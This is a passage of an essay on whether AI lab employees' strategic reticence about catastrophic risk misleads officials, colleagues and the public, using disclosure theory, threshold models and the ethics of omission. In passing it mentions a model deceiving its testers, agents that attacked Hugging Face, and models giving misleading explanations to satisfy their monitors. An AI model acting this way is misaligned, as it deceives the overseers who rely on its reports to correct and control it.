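Unravelling also requires that the speaker has the information and that her audience knows she has it (Duke University course notes, 2025). In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped this assumption. If a company's manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether he is hiding bad news or has no news.

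How much an official can learn from an employee's silence depends heavily on how likely she is to know the answer. He might ask her whether her company's latest model deceived its testers, which he thinks is 20% likely. She will reassure him if she knows that it didn't, and otherwise she will say nothing. If he is sure that she would know, he can conclude from her silence that the model deceived its testers. If only half of such employees would know, then in 100 such conversations, 50 employees would not know and would say nothing, 40 would know that the model behaved well and say so, and 10 would know that it deceived its testers and say nothing. The model would have deceived its testers in 20 of the 60 silent cases (the 10 that employees are hiding and a fifth of the 50 they don't know about), so the official should raise his estimate from 20% to 33%. If only one employee in ten would know,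 he should raise it to just 22%.

An employee who stays silent about alarming news therefore looks the same as colleagues who have none. Teaching notes from the Kellogg School of Management give a general formula for this situation, in which buyers pay more for a silent seller's goods than they would if they knew the goods were bad. At a lab, most staff haven't seen any given test result, and those who have seen it have usually promised not to discuss it. If everyone who has seen the result would keep quiet whatever it was, the official should leave his estimate at 20%. Nobody needs secret data to have an opinion about the chance of catastrophe, but plenty of researchers have never settled on a number.

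In Grossman's example, the seller also knows that every buyer wants more apples. A researcher may not know whether a particular official will think less of her for giving a high estimate or a low one. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies speakers who are unsure what their audience wants. It cites research finding that restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings don't disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones do, to stand out from those below them. A diner who assumed the worst about every silent restaurant would avoid some of the cleanest ones, and an official who assumed that every silent researcher was extremely worried about AI risk could be just as wrong.

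But officials may be more likely to make the opposite mistake. An official who believes that frightened researchers would speak up will take their silence as good news. That belief is natural, since people expect an engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse to tell someone, and newspapers do report it when AI researchers resign and warn of danger. Strategic reticence misleads these officials the most, because they think they would have heard if researchers were frightened.

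### When everyone leaves out the same thing

Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, worked out how wrong a listener can be if he misunderstands how someone chooses what to report. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the listener thinks the two are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she had decided to report those three flips before seeing them, the listener should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. If she reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and he should be only 6% confident.

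If a researcher describes three encouraging safety results, an official needs to know whether she picked them because they were encouraging, since her words would be the same either way. With enough results to choose from, she could support almost any conclusion without lying. Davis pointed out that even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips.

If only one person reports selectively, listeners can notice by comparing her account with other people's. Davis was more worried about well-meaning people who all leave out the same things because they are under the same pressure. This could easily happen at AI companies, where staff work under similar media rules and have heard the same arguments for caution. An official who consults ten safety researchers instead of one may still miss the same information.

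Davis also tried to quantify the damage. In his model, society has to make a decision that depends on nine facts. Three are awkward for the people in charge, three are welcome to them, and three are neutral. He measured the quality of the decision with a formula whose score is highest, at 3.17, when all nine facts get equal attention. If everyone suppresses the awkward facts, the score is 2.58. If each person mentions one awkward fact, but different people choose different ones, the public hears all three, though only a third as often as the others. The score is then 3.03, about 4% below the maximum.

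Davis chose these assumptions partly to make the arithmetic easy, and warned readers to be sceptical of them. But the model suggests that mild reticence might do surprisingly little harm if people hold back different things. One employee could be open about her timelines and another about the state of alignment research, and an attentive official would hear both. The harm is much greater if almost everyone keeps quiet about the same thing, such as wishing that all the companies would stop.

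He thought people could repair some of the damage by telling listeners what kinds of things they leave out, if they could do so without getting into trouble. A listener who knows that a speaker leaves out all the extreme possibilities can correct for it.

### Colleagues who misjudge each other

Lab employees can also be wrong about what their own colleagues think. Richard Ngo (2025), in *Power Lies Trembling*, discusses this using economist Timur Kuran's book on preference falsification, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran argues that people adjust the political views they express to fit those they hear around them, so a position can stay dominant long after most people have privately abandoned it. In one 1970s study, 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47% believed that most white Americans did.

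An employee who keeps quiet for strategic reasons can cause preference falsification in her colleagues. They can't see her reasons, so she looks to them like one more person who is comfortable with the race to build AGI, and some of them may then hide their own doubts to avoid standing out. Her own silence isn't preference falsification, because she isn't giving in to social pressure.

A few silent people can have a large effect. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

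If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter thought newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

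In general, if F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r.

The same thing could happen among employees deciding whether to criticise the race. Suppose a lab has 100 safety-minded employees who all privately want the race to stop. Five will say so whatever anyone else does. Ten more will say so once 5 people have, 20 more once 20 people have, and 40 more once 40 people have. Another 20 never will. The last five are keeping quiet to preserve their influence with executives, not because they are afraid of their colleagues.

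The first five speak and the next ten join them, but the count stops at 15 because the next group is waiting for 20. If the five strategic employees had spoken too, the total would have reached 20, then 40 and finally 80. Each of the five could correctly say that speaking alone would have changed nothing, since a 16th critic wouldn't have prompted anyone else to speak. But together they kept 60 colleagues quiet. An outsider who counted 15 critics would probably conclude that most of the safety staff supported the race, when all of them wanted it to end.

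These numbers are invented to produce a dramatic result. If the group of twenty had been waiting for 25 people instead of 20, the strategic employees would have added only their own five voices. Real people are also less rigid than the ones in Granovetter's square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is in the group. At a lab, for example, someone who normally waits for others to speak might post her real opinion after a bad week, adding the one voice everyone else was waiting for.

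At least one lab employee has described something like a threshold. The Anthropic employee who wrote in 2025 that a global moratorium would be an improvement also said that if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly, "I would probably quit for decision theory reasons". The employee didn't think enough people elsewhere reasoned this way. That may well be right, but an employee at Anthropic has to judge the views of people at OpenAI or Google largely by what they say, so silence at those labs affects that judgment.

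Ngo also concludes that an employee's decision about whether to speak is evidence about what others will decide, because people with similar beliefs and similar jobs tend to reason alike. If she stays quiet because a hundred colleagues could make the same point, many of them are probably staying quiet for the same reason.

He also lists several ways threshold models are too simple. They treat support as all or nothing, although most people are noncommittal on most issues, and they can't represent momentum. They also assume everyone's example counts equally. An engineer at a lab will usually care much more about what her team leader says than about what a stranger in another office says, so a handful of respected people could matter more than these models predict.

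Once people start speaking, opinion can also overshoot. According to Kuran, white Americans who had hidden their opposition to segregation later hid their opposition to affirmative action for fear of being called racist. Something similar could happen in AI safety. A participant in the 2025 exchange warned that if people came to expect safety researchers to speak out against the race, the researchers would soon face pressure to say more than they believed. Optimists would then keep quiet instead, and the journalist's average would be too high.

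### Knowing that everyone knows

Every employee in a company could privately know that most of her colleagues are worried and still not act, because she doesn't know whether those colleagues know it too. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People need something close to common knowledge before they will do anything that is safe only if others do it too.

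Ngo takes an example from Naunihal Singh's research on military coups in Ghana. In 1978 nearly all the country's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they couldn't confirm this with each other because a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the military command. The general used it as an excuse to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup.

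Meetings can also create a false consensus. Singh describes how plotters might open a meeting with a few people who confidently support a coup, and then ask whether anyone objects. If nobody does, everyone leaves believing the others agreed, even if most opposed it. A lab could do this by accident if a manager opened a launch meeting by calling on three people eager to release a model, then asked for objections. If the worried staff all stay quiet to save their influence for a more dangerous model, each of them will leave thinking she is alone.

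Neel Nanda's suggestion that employees state their views in a company-wide chat channel would help with this, since hundreds of colleagues would see the message and know that the others had seen it. It wouldn't help officials, who can't read the channel, but Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 reached both audiences. So many people read it that any lab employee could assume her colleagues had seen it and expected her to have seen it too. Some of the reaction may therefore have come from people who learned nothing new about AI but now felt able to discuss it.

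### What officials conclude from calm people at work

An official who visits a lab sees safety researchers writing code, eating lunch and planning next year's projects. He may reasonably think that people who expected a disaster wouldn't behave like this.

A researcher's decision to work at an AI lab is reasonable but fairly weak evidence that she doesn't consider AI extremely dangerous. Say an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that she does. He guesses that 60% of people who believed this would still work at a lab, along with 95% of those who didn't. When he learns that she works at one, he should lower his estimate from 50% to 39%. If he knew that many people take these jobs because they are frightened, he might think that believers were just as likely to work there as anyone else, and he would have no reason to change his estimate. The researcher could correct his mistake by explaining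 in a sentence or two why she stays, but if she keeps quiet about both her fears and her reasons for staying, he has only her behaviour to go on.

Lab employees who explain their concerns about AI risk might not persuade officials. Nate Soares thought that people in policy organisations already have replies to worried lab staff, such as that the staff clearly don't believe what they are saying, or would act differently if they did. An official who thinks like this will discount even a blunt warning from someone who stays at the company. Speaking openly while staying may therefore do less for public understanding than its advocates hope, though probably still more than silence.

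Another participant in the 2025 exchange claimed to know "on very good authority" that some politicians respond to the case against the AI race by asking whether the experts support stopping. These politicians may also suspect that the experts just want more money for their own projects. If this is right, researchers who describe the danger without saying what they want done about it are leaving out what politicians most want to hear.

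This is weak evidence. The writer named no politician, gave no numbers and didn't say who had heard the question. The writer was also arguing that lab staff should speak out, which the story supports. Soares's report that several elected officials had made a similar point to him is stronger evidence because he heard it himself, but he too was campaigning for lab staff to speak out. Politicians who talk to campaigners against the AI race may also be unusually interested in stopping it.

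Even if politicians often ask this question, an honest answer wouldn't settle it for them, because lab researchers disagree. Some want a halt now, some want one later, when there is clearer evidence of misalignment and AI systems can help with the research, and some don't want one at all. One OpenAI employee in the exchange said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought there was only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades, and opposed a pause. A politician who learned that the experts were divided would still know more than one who thought they were all happy to continue.

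### How much listeners can find out anyway

Nanda thought people should always assume that someone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind in public. If everyone did this, reticence would mislead nobody. He admitted, though, that someone who took his interview with 80,000 Hours as a complete account of his views might draw the wrong conclusions. He considered this a real drawback but thought reticence was still worth it.

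Listeners adjust for bias in what companies say, but they may not do it correctly. An official who thinks AI companies play down the dangers of their products will take a mild remark as a sign of something worse, while one who thinks they exaggerate those dangers to impress investors will assume the danger is even smaller than the remark suggests. And when a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 40% both say that "the risks are real", an official can't use a general rule about company speech to work out which of them thinks the risk is high.

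Officials can also listen to people outside the companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has no employer to protect. Someone who wants to know whether serious scientists believe AI could destroy humanity would learn more from him than from an unknown engineer, and another hundred engineers might add very little.

Geoffrey Hinton can't say what lab employees believe after working with models he hasn't seen. An official might accept that Hinton is worried and still suppose that the people building the systems have found reasons not to be. Only those people can tell the official whether that is true. So lab employees' silence probably does little to hide the possibility of extinction, which famous people often discuss, and more to hide how many insiders take it seriously and what they want done about it.

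A commenter on Ngo's review thought the public already accepts that AI has a sizable chance of causing a catastrophe. People feel free to say so, the commenter argued, but nobody dares to call for the enormous sacrifices that such a chance would justify. Each person sees everyone else doing nothing and assumes the others have good reasons. Another commenter doubted that ignorance of other people's views was the main problem. Nearly everyone knows that nearly everyone is concerned about climate change, for example, but governments still struggle to pass measures that make daily life more expensive. If AI is similar, perfect candour from the labs would improve public understanding without necessarily changing policy.

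Events may also change public opinion more than statements do. The second commenter thought the public would take AI seriously only after something like Hiroshima, meaning a shocking event that made headlines worldwide but didn't necessarily kill anyone, such as a huge economic crash caused by an AI system. The first commenter replied that there may be no such warning. Car crashes vary in severity, so people learn from the small ones, but an AI that tried to take over might either fail and do no damage or succeed and kill everyone, with very little in between.

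The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 counts somewhat against that reply. OpenAI's agents did real damage without injuring anyone, and senators were demanding answers within weeks. Employees' testimony still has value after an incident like this, because outsiders need to know whether it was a freak accident or behaviour that testers see every week, and lab employees are the ones who know.

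### Reactions since September 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of whether insiders' statements change what politicians say. Politicians from both parties responded to Coxon's post with alarm, but the post came only about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much of that alarm the post caused.

A second burst of reactions followed Axios' report in late November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK collected several. Representative Greg Casar wanted Democrats to make oversight of the labs a priority, and Shannon Watts, founder of the gun control group Moms Demand Action, wanted Democrats in Congress to prioritize the issue. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Neera Tanden, a former adviser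 to President Biden, argued that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control.

This time the politicians were responding to what employees had said, although the article also described alarming behaviour by the models, such as giving misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Their response suggests that insiders' opinions can get officials' attention even after years of similar warnings from Hinton and others. However, these were quick public comments from people on one side of politics, selected by a news site, so they don't show what most members of Congress thought, let alone most voters.

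Investors may have reacted too. On the day the article came out, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price, but the drop came in premarket trading, and share prices fall for many reasons.

Schatz also described the alarm as "nearly universal". If he meant alarm among the people building AI, the article's anonymous sources could not show that. He might have been right, or he might have heard mainly from the most frightened people, just as an official a year earlier might have heard mainly from the calmest.

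A survey could show which impression was closer to the truth by asking lab employees what they think about the danger and what they believe most of their colleagues think. The study of segregation found a large gap between those two answers. A similar gap among lab staff would mean that silence had misled even the employees, who are much better placed than any senator to know what people at the labs believe.

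## Whether reticence is dishonest, and who is owed candour

An employee who stays silent about AI risk can leave people with false beliefs, but that doesn't show that she has wronged them. People leave things out of almost everything they say. Anyone who accuses her of dishonesty has to explain why she owed it to a particular listener to share what she believes about the risk.

The usual argument for candour towards the public is that AI might kill everyone, so everyone has a claim to know what the people building it think of the danger. A lab employee also knows things that outsiders can't find out. And because she goes on building AI without complaint, people will take her silence for approval.

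### Who has a claim to know

People who live beside a chemical plant have a strong claim to know what is in its tanks. They bear the risk, most of them never agreed to it, and if they knew about it they could move away or vote for stricter rules. People exposed to risks from AI are in a similar position, except that they can't move away.

People who live near a chemical plant may not have a claim to know how frightened its chemists are, because an inspector can measure the pressure in a tank and look up how often such tanks fail. Nobody can assess superintelligence that way, and expert judgement is a large part of the evidence about it. The public therefore has a stronger claim to know what AI researchers believe than the plant's neighbours have to know what its chemists feel.

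That claim is mainly against the companies and their leaders, who decide what to build. They have already admitted that AI could cause extinction, but they have little reason to announce how many of their staff think the danger is high or want the work to stop. If the public is owed that information, only the staff are likely to provide it.

An employee also has less special knowledge to share than the accusation suggests. Her contract usually bars her from disclosing test results. Her 25% estimate of catastrophe is mostly a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, so an outside researcher's judgement may be as good. She does know better than any outsider what she and her colleagues believe.

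*The Duty to Object* (2018), by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, examines when people have to speak up because someone else has said something false or unwarranted. She thinks this duty is more like the duty to give to charity than the duty to keep a promise. If two people promise to visit a friend in hospital, one of them can't skip the visit because the other went. But someone who hears a false rumour about a colleague has less reason to object if three other people already have. The duty also depends on status. A tenured professor has a greater duty than a junior colleague to object to a sexist remark, because people are more likely to listen to him and he has less to lose.

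Lackey also argues that each person can raise only a limited number of effective objections. Someone who raises 35 gets a reputation as a complainer, but 35 people can raise one each without being seen that way. It can therefore make sense to save an objection for an occasion when nobody else is objecting. Reticent employees reason in a similar way, and this may be the most respectable version of their argument.

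But sometimes there is no such choice. Lackey imagines a cancer researcher at a conference who hears a colleague speak hopefully about a treatment. The researcher has tried it for three years and found it ineffective and often harmful. He can normally choose which mistakes about cancer to correct, but he has to correct this one because he can stop her from wasting years on it. Lackey calls this an epistemic rescue. Professional roles can create the same kind of duty. A doctor may choose which discredited treatments to criticise, but she must speak up if her own patient is relying on one.

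On this account, a safety-minded employee doesn't have to answer every complacent article about AI, particularly when Geoffrey Hinton and others are already doing so. But suppose an executive tells a senator that the company's safety staff are confident they can control its next model, and a member of that staff sitting beside him knows that most of them aren't. Unlike Hinton, she can correct the executive, so her duty to speak is about as strong as the cancer researcher's.

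Lackey was writing about replies to other people's statements, so she doesn't show that an employee must volunteer her fears when nobody has said anything false. According to the abstract of the published version, *The Duty to Object* (2020), the duty belongs to communities and other groups rather than to individuals. This view fits the labs quite well. If a company's safety researchers jointly owe the public an honest picture, a few of them could provide it while the rest kept quiet without wronging anyone. But if nobody provides it, none of them is excused by the fact that a colleague could have.

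### Whether silence suggests approval

Another philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, argues that people in a conversation are entitled to assume that anyone who stays silent on hearing a claim accepts it, unless they have reason to think otherwise. Conversation is cooperative, so a person who silently rejects the claim risks misleading the others about her view, and perhaps about whether the claim is true.

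Lackey (2018) disagrees in *Silence and Objecting*, because people keep quiet for many other reasons. They may lack power, come from a culture that discourages open disagreement, or be too tired to argue. Some are picking their battles, like parents who don't want their teenagers to stop listening to them. Listeners usually can't tell which reason applies, so Lackey doubts that they can generally infer anything from silence.

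She seems right about employees who never comment in public. A company's blog post isn't a conversation, so nobody should take the silence of thousands of staff as agreement. Goldberg's principle is more plausible when a podcast host says that the labs seem to have things under control and the researcher changes the subject to her latest paper.

An alignment researcher's job may make her silence more misleading. Nate Soares accepted that a company could fairly be annoyed if a researcher kept raising distantly related politics on podcasts, but he thought the race to superintelligence was different, partly because of "alignmentwashing", the use of alignment research to excuse risky work. If he is right, she has more reason than a colleague who maintains the billing software to correct the impression of approval, because people already cite her work to reassure the public.

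### What professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its Code of Ethics in 2018. The code obliges members to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If their leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". But members should first assess the situation carefully, because careless or misguided reports can also do harm. The code also requires full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", which need not mean everyone.

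The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to put public safety first. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". She must also include all relevant information in professional reports, statements and testimony.

Neither code by itself settles much for a lab employee. Many AI researchers don't belong to the ACM, and few are licensed engineers. The engineers' rule also fits a weak bridge better than a general fear of superintelligence, because there is an accepted standard for how much weight a bridge should hold. Nor does the rule cover an employee who has never told her managers that she thinks a model is too dangerous, because they haven't overruled her.

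But both codes direct a warning to someone who can act on it. An employee could comply with both without telling a podcast audience her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. She would find it much harder to justify giving incomplete testimony to a legislature.

### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture went much further than either code. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. They had in mind people who think it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but consider this infeasible. Such people promote weaker measures instead and, to be taken seriously, keep quiet about wanting a stop, while taking care not to say anything false.

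Alfour and Leahy wrote that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying", whatever the intention. They called it lying for personal gain because they thought its purpose was to win influence. They also said it had directly obstructed their work. When they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, but Alfour and Leahy believed that many of the supposed opponents privately agreed with them.

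Alfour and Leahy's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises particular safety measures as its models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had described such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They thought many supporters of these policies privately wanted a moratorium. They also argued that people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom, because deception has more unintended consequences than deceivers expect and junior people copy it from their leaders.

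Many replies objected to their definition. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention this in brief conversations. People therefore predictably believe that he doesn't take them, but he hasn't lied. If this counted as lying, honest people would have to recite trivia about themselves all day. He wasn't sure what would give him a duty to tell the world that he wished AI development would stop, but suggested that someone with a large following on AI might have one.

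This defeats the definition as Alfour and Leahy wrote it, but they could repair it by covering only beliefs that matter to the listener.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Alfour and Leahy's post accused them of using a loaded word to win the argument. People don't usually call this lying, the commenter said, and "mislead" would have been fairer. The commenter also denied that it is dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided he doesn't hide his preference for $20 elsewhere. This is a good defence of what many people do, but Alfour and Leahy were complaining about people who do hide their preference.

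In *on lies and liars*, a follow-up, Alfour described the reply he liked least. A critic had argued that if leaving things out were already lying, witnesses who swear to tell the truth and nothing but the truth wouldn't also need to swear to tell the whole truth. The critic has a point about the word "lie". But courts demand the whole truth because a witness can mislead them by leaving things out, so the oath also supports Alfour's complaint.

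Others said they had been open or disagreed. One commenter, apparently Christiano, wrote that he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce the risk below 5%. Someone with that view isn't hiding a wish to stop immediately. A third said he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think it very important to get everyone to say such things publicly. Alfour and Leahy didn't cite any private conversation that readers could check, so it is hard to tell how many of the people they accused were hiding anything.

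The charge of personal gain is weaker still. A person who wants influence to prevent a catastrophe may be deceiving herself, but most people wouldn't describe her as acting for personal gain. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant says she once had a very similar complaint but became more sympathetic to people working with the government after moving to Washington. She still agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was wrong.

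Another commenter worried that people in AI policy also pressed newcomers to stay quiet. An employee needs a better justification for persuading a colleague not to testify than for withholding her own opinion, because she is making the choice for someone else.

### How people understand company speech

Neel Nanda appeals to convention. He thinks listeners should expect company representatives to hold things back, and he considers such caution ordinary professional responsibility in most industries. In interviews that aren't purely technical, he tries to say only true things and to avoid topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He accepts that this will still mislead some people.

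A convention can excuse a speaker only if her listeners know about it. Most people know that a press officer is paid to be positive. Fewer would expect a scientist to hold back when she talks for three hours about how AI could go wrong, since her frankness about some dangers suggests that she is being frank about all of them. The convention is also a better excuse for leaving a topic out than for describing it misleadingly.

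Nanda said he was asking whether the company was behaving reasonably, rather than whether the net effect was to mislead the world. This may be why he and Soares found it hard to agree. A company can have an ordinary media policy while one of its researchers still has a duty to correct a particular listener. If she can't do so without breaking the policy, she has to decide whether the interview is worth giving.

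She might reply that preventing a catastrophe matters more than informing people. Suppose her silence leaves a thousand listeners underestimating the danger, but lets her keep influence that reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80,000 lives on average. If she could be sure of those figures, few people would blame her for keeping quiet.

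The employee can't be sure of saving 80,000 lives. And if saving them can justify misleading a thousand listeners, it can probably justify lying to them too, which most reticent people don't want to accept. An employee who accepts this reasoning but says she would never lie needs some other reason not to. The people she misleads are also among those she is trying to save, and many of them might have preferred to hear the truth and decide for themselves.

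### Policies that work only in secret

In *Lying*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1999) proposed a test for such justifications. A person who thinks a deception is justified should ask whether she could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those she means to deceive. Her own conscience isn't enough, because she has an interest in the answer. The approval of friends who share her aims isn't enough either.

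An employee who doesn't give probabilities in interviews, because people quote them without the context, could say so publicly. Her listeners might disagree with this policy, but it would still work. If she gave senators a lower figure than she believes so that they would trust her later, she would have to keep that secret, because senators who knew would ignore the figure and stop trusting her.

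An employee can pass the test without revealing her secret. A city can announce that some of its police cars are unmarked without saying which. Similarly, an employee who fears speeding up a race could explain that she never discusses when AGI might arrive, and why. Reasonable people could accept that without knowing her estimate.

WWURA's *Lying*, a review of Bok's book, quotes her observation that liars prefer a "free-rider" status, deceiving others without being deceived themselves. The employee who shades her figure for a senator benefits in this way from other experts' honesty. He listens to her because other experts have usually told him what they think, and if they all shaded their figures, hers would be worthless.

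Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, would have rejected Bok's test. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. This follows fairly directly from judging actions by their effects, because publicity changes the effects. A trusted expert who understates a danger may prevent a panic, but if everyone learns that experts do this, nobody will believe the next reassurance. Sidgwick also thought the doctrine itself should stay mostly secret, since people who heard it might use it to excuse bad behaviour.

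Bernard Williams, a later philosopher, called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to the idea of a small elite who know the real reasons for a policy and manage everyone else through beliefs the elite doesn't share. John Rawls likewise held that people should be able to know and accept the principles that govern their society. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that an unwelcome conclusion can still be correct.

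Even someone who thinks Sidgwick was right in principle should be wary of using his argument at a lab. It works only if the policy stays secret, and a policy of reassuring officials is hard to hide when hundreds of colleagues have heard the employee's real views. Nobody outside can check her reasoning, so no one will correct her if she has overestimated her influence. She would also be relying on much the same argument as an executive who conceals a danger because he sincerely believes that his company must win.

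### Two narrower standards

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause extinction, tried to find a standard of honesty that people could keep without exception. He began with his default rule of never saying anything literally false. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic, so he couldn't claim to follow it absolutely. He also thought the rule favoured people who can quickly find a true but evasive answer to "How are you?"

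He proposed that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, if asked, should accurately describe when they would lie. They should be willing to defend each of those exceptions in public. He stressed that this doesn't permit someone to lie whenever she would admit to it afterwards. Under his proposal, the questioner also may not use such a conversation to extract a particular secret.

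Under this code, a senator's aide could ask a researcher when she would tell Congress something she believed to be false, and she would have to answer frankly. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, valued this kind of discussion because it shows people where each of them draws the line. The aide would then know how much weight to give her testimony, which he couldn't learn from a general promise to be truthful.

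Yudkowsky also considered consistent refusal, known as Glomarization. A navy can decline to say whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons, as long as it gives the same answer about submarines that carry none. A person can't do this for every subject without refusing to answer almost everything, but it could work for AGI timelines. If employees who expect AGI in two years and employees who expect it in thirty all decline to give a date, a refusal doesn't reveal which group an employee belongs to.

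Meta-honesty falls short here mainly because strategic reticence rarely involves a lie. Zack Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* that people constantly choose which true things to say in order to look good or get what they want. If a rule forbids only falsehoods, they will achieve the same effect another way. So the aide would also need to ask, "What do you leave out when you talk to us?"

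People who are deceived may not care much whether someone lied to them or left something out. *The surprising costs of silence*, a paper Yudkowsky cited, compared lies told for someone's benefit with omissions in seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought the omission was more ethical, while the people they were speaking to often thought the opposite, because they cared more about whether the deception helped or harmed them. A senator might therefore give an employee little credit for never having told him anything false.

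Davis (2019) was more concerned about what a group's silence does to its own thinking. *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* describes a hypothetical group that wants accurate beliefs but also wants grants from an emperor who punishes criticism. Its members resolve to speak the truth unless doing so would make the grants x% harder to get. Above that threshold, they will mislead people in any way short of outright lying.

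A group that withholds points to protect its influence has to decide how much influence it is willing to lose, using beliefs its earlier omissions have already distorted. Suppose a safety team decides to drop any point that would reduce its influence by at least 20%. After a year of cautious meetings, its members have heard fewer alarming arguments, so the danger seems smaller and the influence more valuable. They lower the threshold to 10%, and the next year's meetings are even more cautious. Davis argued that this slide naturally stops only at a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. He thought there were two, telling the whole truth and doing everything short of lying to win the grant.

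Commenters were sceptical. One noted that American law protects free speech with many exceptions and hasn't slid to either extreme. Another thought almost no organisation is at either of Davis's two points. A third said complete openness is impossible because nobody has time to write down every inconvenient thought. When a commenter asked for evidence, nobody provided any in the published discussion. Davis conceded that his example favoured his side, since readers would have felt differently about people who kept quiet to protect their families.

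So the slide isn't inevitable, but a safety team could easily begin it. The risk is greatest if its members soften their views among themselves as well as in public, because then nobody keeps an accurate record of what they originally believed.

### Three answers to the same question

Take the employee who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and suppose someone asks her for a figure.

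Declining to answer is the easiest form of reticence to justify. An employee who won't give her view of AI risk leaves her listener free to ask someone else or to discount what she does tell him. She can defend the policy openly, and if she applies it to everyone, her refusal reveals little about her view. The listener may still have a claim to her answer, particularly if he is responsible for public safety, but she hasn't tried to make him believe anything false.

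Or she could tell a journalist that the chance is "at least 5%". This is true, but she knows he will print 5%. Nanda's convention offers her some excuse, since experienced readers discount what company staff say. The journalist can also call other researchers, and few of his readers will make an important decision because of her number. But those points mainly limit the harm. She has still chosen a figure that she expects thousands of people to misunderstand, when she could have declined to give one.

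Giving the same answer to a legislator who asks her directly is worse. Suppose he will support a licensing law if he thinks the chance is above 10%. He hears "at least 5%", takes her to mean about 5%, and votes against it. She can't say that her real estimate was irrelevant, as the commenter's iron supplements were, because he asked for it. He was also deciding on behalf of the people who bear the risk, and by misleading him she has in effect made part of that decision for them.

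Her usual reason for reticence is weak here too. She wanted to keep her influence so that powerful people would make safer choices, and one of them has just asked for her help with such a choice. She may think that a frank answer would make him stop listening, or make him want to win the race. But she could decline to answer or ask to speak to him privately without misleading him. Softening the figure works only if he doesn't know she is doing it, so it also fails Bok's test.

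It is harder to judge whether real answers are honest. According to a rough transcript from a commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, at a 2023 Senate hearing what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then recommended outside testing of AI systems and control of where computing power goes. The commenter thought this didn't accurately summarise Matheny's beliefs and would mislead people about what experts think. Another commenter was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

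Outsiders can't tell who was right. Someone who has thought about AGI for years may sincerely not know how dangerous it is. But if a witness does have a figure in mind, saying "I don't know" is worse than declining to give it, because the senator won't realise there is more to ask.

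## Ways of speaking between silence and resignation

An employee can be more open about AI risk without resigning. She can write to her colleagues, talk to an official in private, post under her own name, or sign a letter with many others. These choices differ in how much of her view they disclose, how much of her influence they put at risk, and whether a rival company or government would learn something that makes it race harder.

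### Out of public view

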